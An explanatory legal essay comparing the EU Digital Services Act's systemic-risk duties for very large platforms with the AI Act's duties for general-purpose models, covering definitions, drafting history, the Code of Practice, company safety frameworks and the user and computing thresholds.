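# Systemic risk in EU law: from the Digital Services Act to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

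## What do the two laws require?

In EU digital law, systemic risk is roughly the danger that a very large online service or a very capable AI model will cause harm across a whole society. Two laws require companies to look for such risks and reduce them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers online intermediaries, the businesses that carry, store or rank what other people put online. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers artificial intelligence. The systemic-risk rules in these laws apply only to providers of the largest platforms and the most capable AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises compliance with both sets of rules.

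An online platform, such as a social network or marketplace, stores content for its users and shows it to the public. A very large platform is an online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated because it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as an AI model that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. The Act treats the chatbot itself as an AI system, which is the finished product that people use. A company that builds a system on a model is a downstream provider. If a bank builds a customer assistant on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the model's provider and the bank is the downstream provider. The definition of a general-purpose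 model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

### The duties of a very large platform

The DSA's duties follow a yearly cycle. Under Article 34, the provider must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design or working of its service, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. It must do so at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk, from illegal content to harm to minors, and features of the service that the provider must examine, such as its content moderation, advertising and recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees). Counting harmful posts is therefore not enough, because the provider must also assess whether its own ranking shows them to more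 people than would otherwise have seen them.

Article 35 then requires mitigation measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, and that fit the specific risks the provider has found. Examples include changing how the service looks or ranks content, moderating differently, checking users' ages and labelling synthetic images. Palumbo (2026) compares the two regimes in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* and interprets them as letting the company decide which risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. Companies clearly do have a choice about how to mitigate risks. A choice about which risks to mitigate is harder to reconcile with Article 35, which ties the measures to the risks identified, although it does not require providers to eliminate any risk.

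Article 37 also requires the provider to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of its compliance with the DSA's due diligence duties, including those in Articles 34 and 35. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor makes recommendations, and the provider has a month to adopt them or justify in writing why it has not.

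Finally, Article 42 gives the provider three months from receiving the audit report to publish it, along with the results of its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and its response to the audit. The provider may remove confidential material from the public versions, but it must send the complete versions to the Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it has its EU base.

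### The duties of a systemic-risk model's provider

All providers of general-purpose models must have technical documentation and a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models that Article 51 classifies as posing systemic risk have heavier duties. Models usually qualify through a legal presumption that applies once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Their providers must notify the Commission and then meet the four duties in Article 55(1), which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces in *Article 55*.

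Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do what it should not, for instance help with a cyberattack after it has refused once. The provider must document these tests. The DSA has no real equivalent, because Article 35 lists algorithm testing only as one possible measure.

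The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. This single clause is the closest equivalent to Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the DSA also requires providers to take both into account. But on its own, Article 55 gives companies very little guidance on what a good assessment would look like, because it sets no yearly cycle and lists neither features to examine nor measures to take. Article 56 leaves such detail to codes of practice, which should cover the type and nature of the risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them.

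Serious incidents are the subject of the next duty. The provider has to track and document them, and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 3(49) counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
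- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition excludes near misses. It also fits awkwardly with Article 55, because it refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, while the duty in Article 55 falls on the provider of a *model*. The harm may well occur inside a product that another company built and runs.

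Last, the provider must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone who steals the file has the model and can remove its safeguards. The DSA's systemic-risk articles contain no matching duty, which is unsurprising because a thief cannot simply copy a social network and run it. The DSA does require a yearly independent audit and a public risk report. Article 55 requires neither, and this difference is harder to explain by the nature of the product.

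A company can fall under both laws at once, for example when it builds a general-purpose model into its own search engine. According to Recital 118, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, if the platform already carries out the DSA's risk management, the corresponding AI Act duties count as fulfilled, unless the model brings significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this works only if the company studies the model and the platform together, since a recommender system can spread one faulty output to millions of people. That seems right, because a test of the model alone would miss this amplification, and a platform review that treated the model as one more feature could miss the model's capabilities.

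### What "systemic risk" means

The DSA never defines "systemic risk". It lists four groups of risks that providers must assess, and Palumbo takes the list to be open-ended, so a risk outside those groups could still qualify. Article 3(65) of the AI Act does define the term, in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model's developer through downstream providers to the people who use their products.

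*AI Act and DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025) traces systemic risk under the AI Act to what a model can do, before anyone has built an application on it, and under the DSA to how a platform is run and how its users behave. Hacker and colleagues describe risk as spreading horizontally under the DSA, from user to user, and vertically under the AI Act, from a model down into the services that depend on it.

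Lawyers disagree about how much the words "Union market" matter. A narrow reading would limit the AI Act to risks with an economic effect, which might exclude large-scale discrimination because its market impact is diffuse. Palumbo doubts that the phrase makes a practical difference, because both laws rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the power to harmonise rules for the internal market, and so should both be read with that market in mind. Hacker and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the shared legal basis. They argue that the DSA's drafters saw no need for a market condition, which makes the AI Act's condition a real and regrettable limit. They still favour a broad reading that treats fundamental rights as part of what constitutes the Union market. The definition's own wording is probably better support for that reading, since it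 names harm to fundamental rights and to society as ways in which a risk can affect the market.

The term comes from finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board and defined systemic risk as a "risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. In 2019 the Parliament and Council reworded this to include damage to the economy of a single member state. Palumbo calls the 2010 regulation the first EU legal framework to introduce the concept, though Hacker and colleagues point to a 1998 directive on payment settlement that already aimed to reduce systemic risk. Financial regulators were worried about cascading failure, in which one bank collapses and cannot pay its debts to others, some of those collapse in turn, and the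 eventual losses far exceed the first bank's own. The 2010 regulation's preamble therefore focuses on an institution's size, its links with others, and whether anyone else could provide its services if it failed. Large-scale harm can occur without such a chain. If a million people lose money to scams written with the same AI model, the total loss is enormous, but no victim's loss caused another's, and the banking system may keep working. The European Commission uses this broader idea when it explains the AI Act's systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

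The AI Act's phrase about the value chain need not mean a return to cascades, because a flaw in a model can appear at the same moment in every product built on it without one product's failure bringing down another. Palumbo finds both ideas in the digital laws, risks that arise *from* a system and risks *to* a system such as public debate, and concedes that the texts leave unclear which systems they protect. Hacker and colleagues are more critical of the AI Act. They argue that research on finance examines how institutions interact, and that a definition tied to the capabilities of single models neglects interaction.

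The two laws also differ from EU financial oversight in who assesses the risk. The Systemic Risk Board is a public body that collects information from across the financial system and issues warnings about it. Under the DSA and the AI Act, each company assesses the risks of its own service or model. A company can estimate reasonably well how many people its product might hurt, but it is much less able to see a failure that would spread through its competitors.

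| | DSA | AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Providers of very large platforms | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| Meaning of "systemic risk" | Four listed groups of risk, no definition | Definition in Article 3(65) |
| Where the risk arises | Design, working or use of the service | Development, marketing or use of the model |
| Assessment and mitigation | Articles 34 and 35, at least yearly | Article 55(1)(b), no interval stated |
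| Further duties | Independent audit (37), public reports (42) | Model evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity (55) |
| Supervisor | Commission | Commission, through the AI Office |

### When the duties began

The DSA came about two years before the AI Act. According to European Sources Online, the duties of the first designated platforms began four months after the Commission notified them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved the AI Act's dates for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, which a separate part of the Act covers.

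| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2022 | The DSA enters into force |
| 25 April 2023 | The Commission designates the first very large platforms |
| Late August 2023 | Systemic-risk duties begin for those platforms |
| 17 February 2024 | The DSA applies to all online intermediaries |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models, Article 55 included |
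| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

For a year, model providers had binding duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes how the AI Office used that year to receive information from providers and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The AI Office still starts with these dialogues, but since August 2026 it has also been able to use formal powers, including fines. White & Case's *EU AI Act enforcement timeline* (2024) explains the last date in the table, 2 August 2027, which is when Article 111(3) allows enforcement to begin for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

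## What did the AI Act take from the DSA, and what from AI companies' own safety frameworks?

The legal structure of the AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models resembles that of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. The risk-assessment method that the EU now offers providers of those models comes mainly from policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. Neither influence was present in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which had no category of systemic risk.

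### How the category entered the AI Act

The 2021 proposal followed EU product-safety law, which bases duties on a product's purpose. Software that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, for example, while a spam filter would not. In *A law for foundation models*, Kai Zenner (2023) pointed out that this approach suits toasters and toys, but that a model with countless possible uses has no single purpose to classify. According to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, suppliers of pre-trained models only had to cooperate with the companies that used them under the proposal.

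The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both had to approve the proposal before it could become law. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, wanted to explicitly exclude general-purpose AI. France, which chaired it next, wanted to cover general-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk purpose. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That position extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the details to later Commission rules. Kutterer notes that a provider could have escaped these duties by banning high-risk uses in its own terms.

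The Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it introduced the term "foundation model" into the text (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023), which is roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose model. According to Kutterer's summary, the Parliament's new Article 28b would have required providers to work with independent experts to identify and reduce the risks they could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law. This already looked much like Article 34 of the DSA, except that it applied to every foundation model, however small its developer.

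In October 2023 the negotiators turned to a tiered approach. An early version set basic duties for all foundation models, heavier duties for "very capable" ones, and separate duties for general-purpose systems with very many users. After the 24 October session, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on some kind of tiered approach.

Google opposed the plan in a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It argued that neither computing power nor the number of users measures risk, since a developer might train two models with the same amount of computation but test one carefully and the other hardly at all. Google preferred to judge models by their test results, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how they are made. If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted it to address new risks from new capabilities,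 with voluntary codes to settle the details. The final Act has a computing threshold, against Google's advice, but it also ties systemic risk to capabilities and leaves much of the detail to codes. That may reflect Google's influence, or only that nobody in 2023 knew how to write the details into a statute.

In November, France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the law from passing. They argued in a joint paper that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, and they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Under their plan, developers would publish model cards, short documents on a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first (Reuters, carried by Inquirer as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). "This is a declaration of war," a Parliament official told Euractiv (2023).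 Companies were divided too. The French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the cost of compliance, while an alliance of small and medium-sized digital firms wanted requirements for foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM, a research centre on such models.

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, and nine days later Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent the other governments a full draft. This note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is the best guide to how the final structure took shape. In it, the Spanish Presidency presents the draft as a merger of the Council's article on general-purpose systems and the Parliament's article on foundation models. The draft worked as follows:

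- All providers of general-purpose models would evaluate their models, document them, respect copyright and mark synthetic content.
- A model would count as posing systemic risk if it had high-impact capabilities or a very wide reach, with a numerical presumption for each.
- Its provider would have to notify the Commission, but could argue that the model did not belong in the category. The Commission could also designate a model on its own initiative.
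- Providers in this category would also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.
- Providers could show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved.

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. The codes of practice gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they wanted, but were backed by binding duties. Fortune (2023) reported that companies that did not sign would have to prove compliance to the Commission. Genna (2024) recounts in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that some governments remained unhappy and talked of reopening the negotiations. Those governments gave way in February 2024, and the Parliament approved the Act in March.

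In the ten days between the Spanish draft and the deal, negotiators limited the duty to evaluate models to systemic-risk models; the draft had required it of every provider. They also changed the definition of systemic risk. The draft's definition covered serious negative effects on "products, capital and services" and on society, including risks to national security, public policy and public health, but did not mention fundamental rights. A compromise text of 7 December, which Kutterer analysed from a leaked copy, included fundamental rights.

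### What came from platform law

Kutterer argues that the AI Act's two tiers follow the DSA, which also places general duties on all online platforms and heavier duties on very large ones. Genna writes that the Commission "probably borrowed" the distinction from the DSA. A Gulf News report also compared the plan to the DSA in October 2023, while negotiators were still discussing it.

These are inferences from resemblance. Tiers are not unique to the DSA, and the Spanish Presidency did not name it as their source. There is better evidence that the idea was circulating close to the negotiations. In 2023 Zenner, who worked for a member of the European Parliament, proposed that the AI Act let the Commission designate "Systemic Foundation Models", as Article 33(4) of the DSA lets it designate very large platforms. He objected that the Parliament's Article 28b would burden small developers as heavily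 as OpenAI. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the think tank Bruegel, makes much the same proposal. It cites Zenner and thanks him for his comments, so the two proposals are not independent.

The procedure for classifying a model most closely resembles the one in the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. A company that meets the DMA's size thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. It may then present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally, although it meets" the thresholds, it is not a gatekeeper. The Spanish draft gave model providers two weeks to notify, and then used exactly the same words. An earlier plan for systems with many users had also used the DMA's two user figures,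 judging by the numbers in Techzine's *AI Act takes shape*. The drafters have published no statement crediting the DMA, but they are very unlikely to have arrived at the same wording independently.

Kutterer, too, traces the right of rebuttal to the DMA, and contrasts it with the DSA, under which a platform that disputes its designation has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did. In Kutterer's view, legislators knew little about which risks come with highly capable models, so they gave providers a chance to show that a particular model was harmless. This is plausible, because inferring a risk to society from a model's capabilities is a scientific judgement that the Commission could easily get wrong, whereas counting a platform's users is a matter of method.

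The phrase "significant impact on the Union market", whose meaning lawyers dispute, may also come from the DMA. To be a gatekeeper, a company must have "a significant impact on the internal market". The Spanish draft used the same words, followed by "due to its reach", as one of its tests for classifying a model. By 7 December the words had moved into the definition of systemic risk. If the phrase does come from the DMA, the drafters were probably thinking about how widely companies use a model, and not trying to exclude harms that don't affect markets. A court would still have to interpret the words as they stand, but their history somewhat supports the broad reading.

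The DSA's wording reappears in the rules on codes. Article 45 of the DSA, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, asks the Commission to ensure that codes of conduct "clearly set out their specific objectives", contain performance indicators and "take due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties". The Spanish draft's article on codes of practice contains both quoted phrases and also expects participants to report regularly on their results. The draft also names the DSA in recitals on how the two laws fit together, one of which became the basis of Recital 118. There the drafters summarised the DSA as a duty to assess systemic risks "stemming from the design, functioning and use" of a service, having written a few pages earlier of a duty to assess systemic risks that "may stem from" the marketing or use of a model. They plainly had the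 DSA's risk articles in mind, though they may not have started from them.

The AI Act left out a large part of the DSA, the yearly audit. According to Stanford CRFM, an earlier Spanish position had required providers of the most capable models to give independent auditors access. This would have been a rough equivalent of the DSA audit, but the duties in the draft of 28 November no longer included it. Google had argued that mandatory external testing was unworkable and endangered trade secrets, and the three governments wanted lighter rules overall, but the published record does not establish who had the requirement removed.

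### What came from the companies

Platform law classes a platform as very large by its number of users, whatever its software can do, so it offers no model for judging a product by its capabilities. The idea that capabilities themselves are the danger came from the debate about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. An influential version appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that the capabilities then spread. They concluded that regulators should set standards that apply before release.

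The paper suggested that regulators might simply treat any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation as potentially dangerous. Kutterer writes that the AI Act adopted this approach with a lower threshold, but doubts that the paper's "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" and the Act's "high-impact capabilities" are the same. As written, they differ, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones on record. A model could therefore qualify without being dangerous, or fall behind more advanced models while remaining just as dangerous.

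Meanwhile, AI companies were writing their own safety frameworks, which tie dangerous levels of capability to safeguards. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, tests for it at intervals, and decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if the tests find it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Kutterer, it sorts systems into AI Safety Levels, each with its own hazardous capabilities and its own measures for containing or releasing a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy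 a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The dates limit what the AI Act could have taken from these documents. Of the company frameworks, only Anthropic's clearly came early enough to influence the deal of 8 December 2023, and the Seoul commitments came after the Parliament had approved the final text. The wider debate did influence the Act. In the December text that Kutterer analysed, a recital on systemic risks mentions the spread of illegal and discriminatory content, which could have come straight from the DSA, alongside easier weapons development and models that replicate themselves. Kutterer suggests that discussions of existential risk, the DSA's approach to harmful content and the shortage of time all contributed to this mixture.

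The companies' methods entered later, through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Providers can voluntarily use this AI Code to show that they comply with the Act's rules for models. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security Chapter over nine months, with comments from providers and civil society. The Act itself allowed for outside material, because Article 56 requires codes to take account of "international approaches", a phrase already in the Spanish draft. The AI Code refers to that article when it lists the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2023 framework had tracked almost the same four, which it called CBRN threats, model autonomy, cybersecurity and persuasion.

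The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls for each signatory to adopt its own safety framework. The framework's main contents closely match the companies' earlier policies and have no counterpart in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

| Element of the AI Code | Similar element in company policies | Nearest rule in the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers: measurable levels of capability, at least one of them not yet reached | Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | None |
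| Safeguards planned in advance for each tier | Anthropic's measures for each level | Measures that fit the risks already found |
| Acceptance criteria: proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy | Mitigation that is reasonable, proportionate and effective |
| Safety margin for errors in the assessment | Tests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind designed to give early warning | None |
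| Security Goal: the attackers that the provider must be able to withstand | Security standards that rise with capability | None |
| Estimate of when a model will reach the next tier | OpenAI's forecasting of catastrophic risks | None |

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is a template for companies that want to follow the AI Code. One of its tiers for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR stresses that the AI Code prescribes neither this tier nor these safeguards.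 The AI Code adopted the form of AI companies' own policies but lets each company decide where its tiers begin.

The safety margin is needed because a model that falls just short of a tier may still be dangerous. The AI Code gives three reasons for this. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because someone gives it better tools. The testers may have failed to draw out its full abilities, or its safeguards may turn out to be easy to get round. A signatory has to allow for all three when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

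The AI Code is more concrete on security than on most subjects. At a minimum, signatories must protect a model against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one. This seems sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

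The acceptance criteria are the sharpest departure from the DSA. If a signatory cannot determine that a model's risks are acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model, or keep it off the market where necessary, then improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA set no point at which a platform must stop. Part of the reason is surely that very large platforms already had tens of millions of users each when their duties began, whereas a developer can decide about a new model before anyone outside has used it.

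The AI Code also covers the kinds of harm that the DSA addresses. Signatories must consider risks to free expression, non-discrimination and democratic processes, and risks from illegal content, among many others. If tiers do not suit one of these risks, the company may choose other criteria for accepting it, but it may not do so for the four specified risks. The AI Code therefore applies the companies' own method most strictly to the dangers they had already chosen to track, and allows them more latitude on the harms that platform regulators know best.

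### What a legal duty adds

Companies' safety frameworks now borrow from the law in turn. METR labels the passages of its template for these frameworks by whether they derive from the AI Code or the AI Act, from California's 2025 law on frontier AI, or from neither. Companies once wrote the frameworks as statements of their own policy, but a company that follows such a template is also writing a compliance document.

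The voluntary commitments have meanwhile weakened in at least one important case. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, its promises to stop when it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited this decision among their reasons.

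A serious argument against pausing alone is that if one developer stops and the rest carry on, the dangerous model will arrive anyway, perhaps from a less careful company. A legal duty partly addresses this problem because it binds every provider that wants to sell in the EU, so a company that holds a model back knows its competitors there face the same rules. But a developer can still avoid the duty by staying out of the EU market.

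Anthropic has signed the AI Code, so it cannot avoid the rule on acceptable risk just by editing its own policy. A signatory must send the AI Office its full framework and every update within five business days, with a log of what changed and why. At least once a year, it must check whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy, which a company can change without explaining why.

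But the signatory still sets its own tiers and judges its own results, so a company that finds a threshold inconvenient can propose and defend a different one. The rule against proceeding also appears only in the AI Code. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify when they must stop, so a provider that has not signed the Code has no express duty to hold a model back.

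The AI Code's standard of quality also depends partly on the companies. Frameworks must be "state-of-the-art", which the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best. If one company weakens its framework, the AI Office can still judge it against the others' practice. But if they all weaken their frameworks, the Office will have to take its standard from outside research, and will find it harder to show that any one of them has fallen short.

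## What makes a platform or a model systemic?

Whether a platform counts as systemic under the DSA depends on how many users it has, while the AI Act classifies models by an estimate of what they can do, usually based on the amount of computation used to train them.

### Counting a platform's users

The threshold of 45 million users in Article 33 of the DSA is about a tenth of the EU population. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the threshold to keep it at a tenth. Platforms publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission designates those that reach the threshold. The heavier duties apply only after designation, even if a platform already has 50 million users. If a platform stays below the threshold for a year, the Commission must end its designation.

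Counting users can be difficult, as the German fashion retailer Zalando's court case against the Commission shows. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other merchants sell through its site. Only the merchants' part is an online platform under the DSA, because it is the only part where Zalando stores and shows information provided by others. Zalando estimated from the value of the merchants' sales that this part had around 30 million users. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people.

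In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, sided with the Commission against Zalando. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), the count depends on how many people saw the merchants' information, whether or not they bought anything. Where Zalando and a merchant sold the same product, customers saw a single page and learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not separate the people who had seen merchants' information from those who had not, so the Commission could count them all.

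Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that Article 33 infringes several fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equality before the law. The General Court accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's business and may be costly, but held that preventing systemic risks justifies them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), the judges found the distinction by user numbers "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", since a platform above the threshold can expose very many people to illegal content. This test is lenient, and a threshold can pass it while being a rather poor measure of risk.

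Both companies have appealed to the Court of Justice, and the Commission has cross-appealed in Amazon's case, according to legal scholar Steve Peers's *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (2026). Challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos are pending before the General Court. In October 2026 that court rejected a challenge from a fourth pornography site, Stripchat, which had continued its case after the Commission withdrew its designation. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the legality of Article 33's threshold and designation procedure among the points at issue. The user threshold has therefore withstood three challenges, but the Court of Justice has yet to rule on it.

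### Estimating a model's capabilities

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to them. Models usually qualify on the first ground, because those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP are presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Unlike platforms, models that qualify on that ground don't need a Commission decision.

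*Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that has planned a large training run may therefore have to notify before the run ends. With its notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, the Commission's guidelines tie this argument to the model's capabilities. A model might plausibly qualify if its training went badly and it performs far worse than its training computation suggests. A provider that argued only that it has few customers would probably be making the wrong kind of argument.

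The second route covers models that the computing test misses. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, and the computation used. The other criteria are the model's kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, reach among businesses, and number of registered end-users. The annex assigns no weights to these criteria, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

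For a conventional language model, anyone who knows two figures can estimate the training computation. The usual rule is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024:

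6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the threshold. Meta would have had to train the smaller model on almost 24 trillion tokens to exceed it.

The rule covers only the main training run, so it gives a minimum for the total computation. Recital 111 also counts fine-tuning, which is later training for particular behaviour, and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the computation used to write it counts towards the small model's total. A provider close to the threshold needs good records of all the computation that went into its model. Without them, it could end up in a position like Zalando's, although no court has yet ruled on how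 to count computation.

### How reach lost its own test

The AI Act nearly had a user threshold too. The Council of the European Union's draft of 28 November 2023 presumed that a model qualified as systemic once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The final Act moved this reach test to Annex XIII and cut the computing threshold to a tenth of the draft's figure.

| | Draft of November 2023 | Final AI Act |
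|---|---|---|
| Computing presumption | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 10,000 registered business users | Presumed enough to classify the model | Presumed to show high market impact, one criterion for the Commission |
| Provider must notify because of reach | Yes | No |
| Other criteria for designation | Parameters or data, training cost, benchmarks | Also input and output types, autonomy, tools, end-users |

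Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, illustrates the change. It would have been below the draft's computing threshold, and would have counted as systemic only if it met the reach test, showed high-impact capabilities in tests, or was designated by the regulator. Under the final text, its computation is enough. The change has the opposite effect on a cheap, mediocre model that half of Europe's small businesses use. The draft would have imposed an automatic duty to notify, but under the final text nothing happens unless the Commission decides to act.

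Recital 111 still contains the separate test for reach that was dropped from the article. Under that recital, high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to count as posing systemic risk, but so is a "significant impact on the internal market" that comes from the model's reach. A recital cannot add a condition that the article leaves out, but it can help to interpret the article. Recital 111 supports reading "impact" in Article 51 as allowing the Commission to designate a model largely for its reach. It is less clear whether such a model could pose a "systemic risk" as the Act defines it, because the definition requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

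### What each trigger misses

A user count is a sensible test of systemic risk where harm grows with the audience. If a recommender system pushes dangerous diet advice at teenagers, a platform with 100 million users will probably do more damage than one with 100,000. For some AI risks, the number of users is nearly irrelevant. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would endanger society even with a dozen customers, if one of them wanted to make one. A regulator that applied the DSA's test to models would learn of such a model only after it had become popular.

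The computing test, by contrast, can miss a model that is widely used. Tens of millions of people may use a model well below the threshold to write letters, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, and a flaw in it would affect them all. The Commission could designate such a model as systemic under Annex XIII, but it would first have to find out how widely the model is used, which the provider has no duty to report.

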